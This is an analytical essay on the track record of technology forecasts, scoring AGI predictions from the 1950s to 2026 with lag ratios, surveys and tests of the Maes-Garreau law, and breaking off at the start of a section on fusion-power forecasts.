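# How well technologists have predicted breakthroughs in their own fields

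## The argument for discounting insiders, and how a forecasting record is scored

Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive come mostly from two groups. Insiders work on the technology, either as leaders or researchers at the companies trying to build it or as researchers elsewhere in the field. Generalist forecasters make predictions about many subjects, from elections to epidemics, and don't specialize in the technology they are forecasting. The two groups' forecasts differ widely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system that matches people across cognitive work.

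The leaders of AI companies predict very capable AI within a few years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026) converts this to roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon'*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Amodei (2026) wrote in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that it might be one or two years away.

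Generalists had given reasons to discount insiders' forecasts before anyone proposed these dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes the teams' written reasons. One team wrote that the predictions of AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and another that experts in any field tend to expect fast progress in it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, found that the vast majority of forecasts still fell far short of what lab leaders were warning of.

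Set out in premises, the generalists' case runs like this:

1. In earlier fields, insiders usually dated the breakthrough too early.
2. AI insiders resemble those earlier insiders in whatever made them too early.
3. AI insiders have no special evidence strong enough to outweigh the resemblance.
4. So a listener should move AI insiders' dates later.

People who make the argument usually leave premise 3 unstated, though much of the disagreement is about it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts premise 2 for company leaders, because they got their jobs through enthusiasm for AI and have money to raise. But it also says that they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei reports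 that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He also notes that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype. Outsiders can see only part of the evidence for a claim like his about AI progress, so they have to decide how far to trust the person making it.

Premise 2 also depends on which insiders are meant. Published AI researchers, most of whom do not run organizations, have made the opposite error on some tasks by predicting progress too late. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Applying the same discount to every AI insider would have made that forecast worse.

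### Inside view and outside view

Suppose someone has a project due in 30 days and plans to do a fifth of it each day. Based on that plan, they expect to finish in five days. If they instead recall that they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, they will expect to need the full 30. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View* uses this example to explain a distinction introduced by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The five-day estimate is an inside view, based on the details of the case, while the 30-day estimate is an outside view, based on how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate.

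Kahneman came to the distinction through an embarrassing forecast by his own team. In 1976 he was helping to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel, and the team guessed that it needed about two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable groups, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman recalls that the expert rated their team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

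Kahneman himself, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, called the match between the estimate of seven to ten years and the actual eight a fluke. He claimed only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside view is nowhere near it. The 40% failure rate deserves as much attention as the delay, because a base rate for a technology has to include the projects that never delivered, and postponing the predicted date does not account for them.

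*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which bases a prediction on a plan and a scenario. *The outside view* quotes their later method for taking an outside view: find a class of comparable past efforts, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the present case at a suitable point in that distribution. Planners of roads and railways can follow these steps fairly literally. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association has encouraged them to do so since 2005, alongside their usual methods.

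For AGI, even the first step is contentious. A forecaster could compare it with earlier predictions about AI, with large engineering projects, or with technologies that improved steadily as investment grew, and would get a different base rate from each. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found a similar problem on a related question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In 2023 they had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI spend eight weeks discussing whether it might destroy humanity. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups were reasoning from the past, but their views barely converged.

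Loose usage adds to the trouble. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* points out that people now also use the two terms for other contrasts. For example, deferring to a superforecaster is not an outside view in Kahneman's sense unless the superforecaster has counted some cases.

### Scoring a date

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names. Once the event has happened, one can compute a lag ratio:

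lag ratio = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

A forecast of 5 years that takes 12 scores 2.4. A score of 1 is exact, and anything below 1 means that the event came sooner than promised. Kahneman's team, with a guess of two years and a wait of eight, scored about 4. Some invented cases show how the measure behaves:

| Predicted wait | Actual wait | Lag ratio | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 years | 2.4 | 7 |
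| 1 year | 3 years | 3 | 2 |
| 20 years | 30 years | 1.5 | 10 |
| 20 years | 10 years | 0.5 | 10 years early |
| 5 years | 11 years so far | at least 2.2 | at least 6 |

The one-year forecast has a worse ratio than the 20-year forecast, although it missed by two years rather than ten. The two columns measure different things and neither is the correct one, so a writer can usually make insiders look good or bad by choosing which column to report.

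The last row is an open forecast. The event has not happened, so the lag ratio has a known minimum but no final value. For a recent forecast, the minimum is uninformative. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Amodei gave a range of two to three years for AI that would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything. In December 2026, someone who thinks this has not happened yet can say only that the ratio will be at least 0.6 or 0.9, depending on which end of the range they use. Both minimums are below 1, so the forecast is not yet late.

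Leaving out open forecasts makes insiders look better than they are, because the events that have already happened tend to be those that came soonest. Including open forecasts at their current minimum scores reduces this bias but still understates the average. The median is less affected by open forecasts. If five forecasts score 0.8, 1.5, 2.4, at least 3 and at least 6, the median is 2.4 however long the last two take, while the mean has no upper limit.

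Forecasters also change their minds. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), that Hassabis thought AGI very likely within five years in April 2026, then said three to five years in June and two to three in October. Kanchwala warns that other outlets give different figures for the earlier forecasts. On these figures, the latest date in his range moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months, whereas the date predicted by someone who says "five years" every year moves a year later each time. In either case, a fair scorer keeps every forecast in the series, since the last one before the event will nearly always look good.

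### What the date meant

A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is wrong if 2030 ends without AGI, but a forecast of "a 50% chance of AGI by 2030" isn't, because it gives even odds that AGI won't arrive by then. If insiders' 50% dates were well judged, about half of their lag ratios would exceed 1, so one late arrival is very little evidence about their judgment. Ten late arrivals out of ten, for unrelated technologies, would be much stronger evidence, because well-judged dates would produce that result only about one time in a thousand. Ten people's 50% dates for the same technology count for not much more than one date, because they all depend on when that technology arrives.

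The Brier score of a probability forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. Old predictions can seldom be scored this way. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, searched for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. Often there was also no simple baseline to show how hard the predictions had been.

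Even a careful forecast can include several dates. In February 2026 the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A headline could use either year. Amodei's "as little as 1–2 years away" is the early end of a range, and he added that it might be considerably further out. Almost no outcome could prove that sentence false. A scorer who files it as "powerful AI in 2027" has recorded a forecast he didn't make and may later mark him down for it. A study that Open Philanthropy commissioned similarly read every old prediction as "event X will first occur in approximately year Y", and many of the verdicts were so odd that the funder advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

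People also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge for themselves (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) took these remarks as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected Astra to fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old, and offered to eat his hat if it did not (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

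An insider's forecast in September 2021 that AGI was five years away would have a perfect lag ratio of 1 on Huang's reading. On Walsh's reading, the forecast would still be unresolved, and its minimum lag ratio would rise every month. OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI, one about outperforming people at most economically valuable work and one about being generally smarter than humans, and a system could meet either without the other. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for it by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Because the definitions differ, Brockman's "now" and Hassabis's "two to three years" do not necessarily conflict.

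Generalists' dates are just as sensitive to wording. XPT superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2060 there would be a system that passes four specified tests, but after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, as Hadshar reports. Naming a judge in advance is a partial remedy, as in another XPT question, which asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

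### Famous failures

Most people learn about this subject from lists of predictions that now look silly. These lists can't show how often insiders fail, because their compilers chose only predictions that failed. If insiders made 1,000 forecasts, someone could fill a book with failures whether 100 or 900 of them were wrong.

Selecting the loudest predictions distorts a sample in a similar way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. One in five is a poor record, but it covers only claims bold enough to attract notice.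 Hit-or-miss scoring also treats a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true.

Stories are also hard to set aside. In an experiment described in *The outside view*, 90% of people chose a medical treatment with a 90% success rate when it came with a happy anecdote, but only 39% chose it when the anecdote was unhappy. With a happy anecdote, 78% chose a treatment that worked only 30% of the time. Open Philanthropy found that both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes, with believers listing prescient predictions and doubters listing disastrous ones. Case histories can show how an error came about and how large an error can be, but estimating how often errors occur requires a sample chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcomes.

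### Three questions inside the word "discount"

People who argue over discounting insiders are often arguing about different things:

- Are insiders too early?
- Are they worse than outsiders?
- What date should one believe instead?

Suppose an insider predicts that a technology will arrive in 5 years, a generalist predicts 40, and it arrives in 12. The insider was too early, with a lag ratio of 2.4, but the generalist, with a ratio of 0.3, was further off by any measure. Discounting the insider's forecast was right, but adopting the generalist's date instead led to a larger error than believing the insider would have.

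Evidence that insiders predict breakthroughs too early therefore doesn't show that generalists do better, and the generalists' track record comes from a different sort of question. Open Philanthropy points out that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters known, looked one to six months ahead. The results are good evidence of skill over months but little evidence of skill over decades.

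Choosing a replacement date is harder still, because even if we knew that insiders' forecasts run late, we would have to decide how to correct for it. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than company leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years". If the case in which 5 years became 12 were typical, the correction could be larger. The middle of Hassabis's October range is two and a half years. Multiplying that by 2.4 gives six years, or late 2032, while adding the seven-year delay gives nine and a half, or spring 2036. The right rule depends on whether delays in earlier fields grew in proportion to the predicted time or stayed about the same length.

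## Human-level AI from the 1950s to 2012, and whether people predict it within their own lifetimes

AI researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since about the time their field got its name, and people who discount forecasts from today's insiders often start by citing those early predictions. Most readers know them from short quotations, some of which mean something different in context. Surveys and larger collections of forecasts better show what the field as a whole expected.

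### The founders' forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called artificial intelligence. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves. They greatly underestimated how hard the work would be. But Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one at the time, because the four knew computers as well as anyone did and had broken the problem sensibly into parts.

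Two other founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, were more specific. In a 1957 talk, which they published the following year, they listed four things that would happen within a decade. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list:

1. "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided that the rules let it compete;
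2. a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs.

Chess is the easiest item to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. That took 40 years instead of the predicted 10, so the lag ratio is 4. The theorem prediction has no single ratio, because the date depends on which theorems count as important. Most theories in psychology still aren't computer programs, so the ratio for the fourth item is at least 6.9. The music prediction has no clear test, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics they meant. Simon mentioned in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was already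 composing music, and that a "competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting.

Forty-one years later, in an email exchange with Rapaport titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the list "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again in the same position. His verdict is easier to defend if one scores only whether the events happened and ignores when.

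Forecasters can correctly predict a milestone but be wrong about what will come with it. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), the first AI researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would turn out to underlie all intelligent behaviour, but Deep Blue could do little besides play chess.

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of such predictions, dates it to 1965, when a book containing the line was published. Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people will keep many jobs. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon relied on the principle of comparative advantage.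 Even if machines were better at every job, it would make economic sense to use them where their lead was largest and leave the rest to people.

Langlois finds that the predictions about work in Simon's essay have held up remarkably well, but that doesn't make his prediction about capability correct. Comparative advantage explains whether a person or a machine will do a job that both could do, and Simon said outright that machines would be able to do the work by 1980. His lag ratio is now at least 3.3.

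Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

Unusually, the mathematician I.J. Good gave an error range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if people managed to build one within a century. That range covers lag ratios from 0.67 to 1.5, and the ratio passed 1.5 in 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would design ever better machines. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. That central date was 16 years later than the one he gave in 1962.

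| Forecaster and year | Event | Predicted wait | Lag ratio in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer chess champion | 10 years | 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Important new theorem | 10 years | depends on the theorem |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critically admired music | 10 years | no clear test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Psychological theories as programs | 10 years | at least 6.9 |
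| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 20 years | at least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 16 years | at least 4 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 25 to 30 years | about 2 or more |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 24 years | at least 2.3 |

These forecasts are poor, but those in the last four rows all depend on roughly the same event, so they count as little more than one failure.

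The table leaves out the most extravagant quotation of the period. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach 1970), a Life magazine article, quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach reports that other researchers thought this might be wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists several reasons to believe him. The article calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the robot's name, and says the robot was ready to explore the moon for months, though it could barely manage a straight corridor. One of the robot's builders complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

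Minsky later recalled that in 1970 he shared McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". The earliest version of that remark Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, so Minsky may have remembered his 1970 views as more cautious than they were. A fair scorer should leave out the Life quotation.

Some of the founders' contemporaries were sceptical. Shannon, who had helped to organise Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered bets at a 1961 panel on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues say the Dartmouth group should by all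 reasonable measures have been more reliable than Dreyfus, but it was less reliable.

Muehlhauser guesses that a careful analyst who spent more than 40 hours on the question in the 1960s would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. He also found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how soon human-level AI might come. Researchers who expected it soon had more reason to write about dates than those who didn't, so we can't infer from the published forecasts what most researchers thought.

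### A survey from 1972

The earliest survey does better on this point. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, the answers were:

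- 20 years or less: 27%
- 20 to 50 years: 32%
- more than 50 years: 42%

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022. Almost all the later surveys she knew of had shorter medians, most of them 30 to 40 years.

In December 2026, 54 years after the poll, the median answer has a lag ratio of about 1.1 if such a system has just arrived, and a little more if it is still to come. Simon's ratio is at least three times as large. The questionnaire's design may partly explain the poll's low ratio. Grace notes that it seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If the true median had been 35, the ratio would be about 1.5, still well below that of any founder in the table.

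The poll has other weaknesses. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Michie gave few details of the method and may not have run the poll himself. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie warned that such predictions had no objective basis and that one could only collect opinions.

The founders may always have been unusual, or the field may have become more cautious by 1972. Muehlhauser interprets several histories as showing that most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was by the early to mid 1970s, and nobody seems to have polled them before then. Either way, a discount calculated from Simon's forecasts would have been far too large for the typical researcher's forecasts in 1972.

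For the next two decades, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser notes that the main collection of forecasts has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The period therefore doesn't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. AI boomed commercially in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. In 1984, senior researchers were already warning that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

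### The 95 dated forecasts

That collection is the largest body of evidence on early AI forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature from 1950 to 2012 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI* and defined human-level AI as "a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance".

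Few of the 95 came as a single year with a probability attached. Stuart Armstrong therefore reduced each to one year by the following rules:

- for a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down;
- for a year with a stated probability of 50%, he took that year;
- for a group of experts, he took the median expert's date;
- for a date that referred to partial AI or to superintelligent AI, he used the date unchanged if the person gave no other;
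- for phrases such as "within thirty years", he read the context and made a judgment.

These rules can produce odd results. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule turns this into a prediction of 2229, a date he plainly didn't mean to single out. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded 50 years apart, although the people who say them probably mean much the same thing.

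Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the forecasts as expert, because the forecasters had worked in AI, software or a related field, and 33 as non-expert, mostly from journalists, writers and amateurs. In 21 of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%), human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. If people had spread their forecasts evenly over the next 75 years, only about 13% would have fallen in a ten-year band, so they do cluster in this range, though about two thirds of each group fell outside it.

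The 15 forecasts whose dates had passed had a similar pattern of horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from both non-expert forecasts and past failures. They had reason to expect this, because experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback on their judgments, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI gets any. Experts are also better at predicting the results of steady work than at predicting new insights. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such problems.

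Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With 62 experts and 33 non-experts, the margin of error on the difference between 34% and 39% is about 20 percentage points either way, so a sizeable difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed. They also acknowledge that two groups can give the same horizons without being equally accurate.

The comparison with failed forecasts is also flawed because most of the failures are early, and the early forecasts come only from people who thought AI was feasible. In *AI timeline predictions* (2012), his first write-up of the data, Armstrong reports that before the 1990s nobody in the collection gave a horizon longer than 50 years. Early doubters usually said that AI was impossible instead of giving a date, so their views don't appear among the 95.

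A later forecast isn't necessarily wrong because it resembles past failures. Predicting human-level AI within 20 years was badly mistaken in 1960, but the same prediction made in 2010 points to 2030 and may turn out to be right. Armstrong thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if well-informed modern experts had arrived at the same range of timelines as their mistaken predecessors. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but the dates predicted around 2010 are only now arriving.

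The paper's practical advice is to be much less certain about any date for AI. Unlike the generalists' discount, which moves the date later, this means widening the range around an insider's forecast to allow for earlier arrival as well.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts later cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that it thought biased or not really about general AI. It added some forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed, ending up with 65. It then replaced Armstrong's single year for each forecast with the earliest year by which the person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. These dates tend to be later than when the forecasters actually expect AI, because someone who agrees that AI will exist by 2060 gets the date 2060 even if they privately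 expect it in 2030.

The medians for forecasts made since 2000 differ greatly between groups:

| Group | Forecasts | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median prediction from people who worked specifically on general AI (AGI) was thus 18 years earlier than the median from people who worked on other kinds of AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also compares the most optimistic members of each group with each other, then the next most optimistic, and so on. AGI researchers' predictions are earlier throughout, by about five years among the most optimistic and at least 60 among the least. AGI researchers may have known more, or optimists may have been likelier to take up AGI research, and the data don't show which. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the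 gap arose because AGI researchers made their forecasts earlier in the period.

Samples of 13 and 16 are small, and the people in them were not randomly selected. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. A search of other groups might have found quite different forecasts. The dates predicted in public statements also tend to be earlier than those in survey answers. When AI Impacts compared the two for similar groups of people, the survey dates were roughly a decade later, although the difference ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later.

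The cleaned collection does support the founders' reputation. Its six earliest forecasts all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole collection. If each forecast had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would have fallen below it only 1.6% of the time.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Many people believe that forecasters predict that human-level AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. Minsky, who died in 2016, did so at the age of 33. He wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

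Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, set out the belief in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium in 2007. He named it after Joel Garreau, author of the book *Radical Evolution*, and Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Maes had collected public predictions of mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and found that every predicted date matched the year in which the forecaster would turn 70.

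The evidence behind the story is thin. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard about the study from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data. Kelly did his own small search for predictions of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes explosive. He found that many people expected it within their lifetimes, but not that they expected it at the very end of their lives.

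Under the weak form of the law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive sometime before they expect to die, and under the strong form, they predict it will arrive just before then. Only the strong form suggests that people base their predictions on when they expect to die, because the weak form can hold even if they never think about death.

Some algebra shows why. Suppose that a forecaster is *a* years old, expects to live to the age of *L*, and gives a horizon of *h* years. They will be *a* + *h* when the technology arrives, so the forecast falls within their lifetime whenever

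*a* + *h* ≤ *L*, or equivalently *h* ≤ *L* − *a*.

A 45-year-old who expects to live to 80 satisfies the weak form by predicting AI at any time in the next 35 years. If everyone said "20 years" regardless of age, everyone up to the age of 60 with the same life expectancy would appear to confirm it.

The strong form requires *h* to be close to *L* − *a*, so the horizon should shrink by one year for each year of age. A fixed horizon doesn't change with age:

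| Age | Horizon under the strong form | Fixed horizon | AI's arrival relative to death, with the fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 20 years | 30 years before |
| 45 | 35 years | 20 years | 15 years before |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years | same year |
| 75 | 5 years | 20 years | 15 years after |

A forecast of "20 years" from a 60-year-old fits both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires forecasts from people much older and much younger than 60.

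### Testing the law

The MIRI collection gives the weak form little support. Kaj Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 forecasts put AI within the forecaster's lifetime. Some people had made several forecasts, and when he kept only each person's first, the count was 19 of 46.

Both counts slightly understate the share of forecasters who expected AI within their lifetimes. Sotala didn't know some people's ages, and he could include them only if they had named a date so distant that they would obviously be dead by then, which left out those who had named a near date. He also listed the exact gap between predicted arrival and expected death for 37 people, again using one forecast each. Of these, 16 expected AI before their deaths, two in the same year and 19 afterwards. About half of forecasters therefore expected AI within their lifetimes.

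The 37 gaps are also a direct test of the strong form. A negative gap would mean that AI arrives before the forecaster's expected death. Grouped by size, they look like this:

| AI's predicted arrival | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 6 to 10 years before | 6 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years after | 2 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
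| More than 20 years after | 10 |

The median gap is two years after death, which is close to the law's prediction, but individual gaps run from 41 years before death to 184 years after it. Only six of the 37 (16%) are within five years of death. In a similar test of 55 forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala found 12 (22%) within five years.

Both figures are close to what chance would produce. Armstrong and colleagues found that the predicted years for AI, excluding those after 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years. If the gaps between the predicted dates and the predictors' expected deaths followed a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread, about 17% would fall within five years of zero even if no one had considered their own lifespan.

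Nine of the 37 forecasts put human-level AI in the last ten years of the forecaster's expected life, counting the year of death itself, compared with three in the ten years before that. This is the best evidence in the list for the strong form of the law. But the pattern would be roughly the same if forecasters predicted AI a fixed number of years ahead, whatever their age. For example, a 50-year-old who says "20 years" is predicting AI ten years before an expected death at 80.

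Comparing horizons with ages avoids this ambiguity. In its cleaned collection, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the number of years they expected AI to take. A correlation of −1 would mean that horizons fell in perfect step with age, and 0 that the two had no linear relationship. The result is almost exactly what one would expect if horizons didn't depend on age. Sotala's own plot of the earlier data also fits that explanation, since it showed younger people more often predicting AI within their lifetimes.

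Nobody would expect a correlation of exactly −1 even if the strong form were true, because people's forecasts vary for many reasons. If each horizon were *L* − *a* plus some random scatter, the correlation would be

*r* = −σₐ ÷ √(σₐ² + σₑ²),

where σₐ is the standard deviation of the ages and σₑ that of the scatter. With ages that typically vary by 12 years and scatter of 26 years, this gives −0.42. Even if AI Impacts had known the ages of all 65 people, the 95% confidence interval around its result would run from about −0.26 to 0.23. That excludes −0.42. But a few forecasts centuries ahead could raise the scatter to 60 years, which would weaken the expected correlation to −0.20, and the data can't exclude that. The MIRI collection is therefore good evidence against a strong tendency and poor evidence against a faint one.

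The assumed lifespan of 80 has little effect on the result. Changing it to any age between 70 and 90 shifts all of Sotala's gaps by the same amount and never puts more than nine of the 37 within five years of zero. It's harder to allow for people, including some futurists, who expect medicine to keep them alive much longer than average. Surveys that recorded respondents' ages would provide a better test than any collection of public statements, because people are more likely to make public statements when they have something exciting to say.

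Maes could still have been right about mind uploading. AI Impacts suggests that the wish to avoid death should affect forecasts most when the technology would prevent death. Uploading might do that directly, while human-level AI might not, so a person could give an unbiased date for AI and a hopeful one for uploading.

The failure of the law is evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking, although AI Impacts takes it as evidence that wishful thinking in general isn't a strong influence on AI forecasts. Researchers of every age might also want AI to come soon because they find it exciting or have built careers on it. If this shortened all their horizons by the same amount, comparing horizons with ages would not reveal it. AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner, which could detect some of this effect.

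## Fusion power

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Forecasts of fusion power are easier to score than forecasts of human-level AI, because physicists can measure how close a machine has come to producing it.

Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when the fuel is extremely hot. The fuel must also be dense enough for them to collide often and hold its heat long enough (the energy confinement time) for the reactions to release as much energy as the heating used. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that below about 50 million °C the fuel radiates heat faster than fusion can replace it, however good the insulation. Energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, and a machine breaks even at a gain of 1. A power plant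 needs a much higher gain because lasers, magnets and the conversion of heat to electricity all waste energy. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that it will likely need a gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for laser ones. The plant must also run reliably at a price people will pay. These steps can be decades apart, so a predicted date for "fusion" means little unless we know which step the forecaster meant.

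### Forecasts from the 1950s

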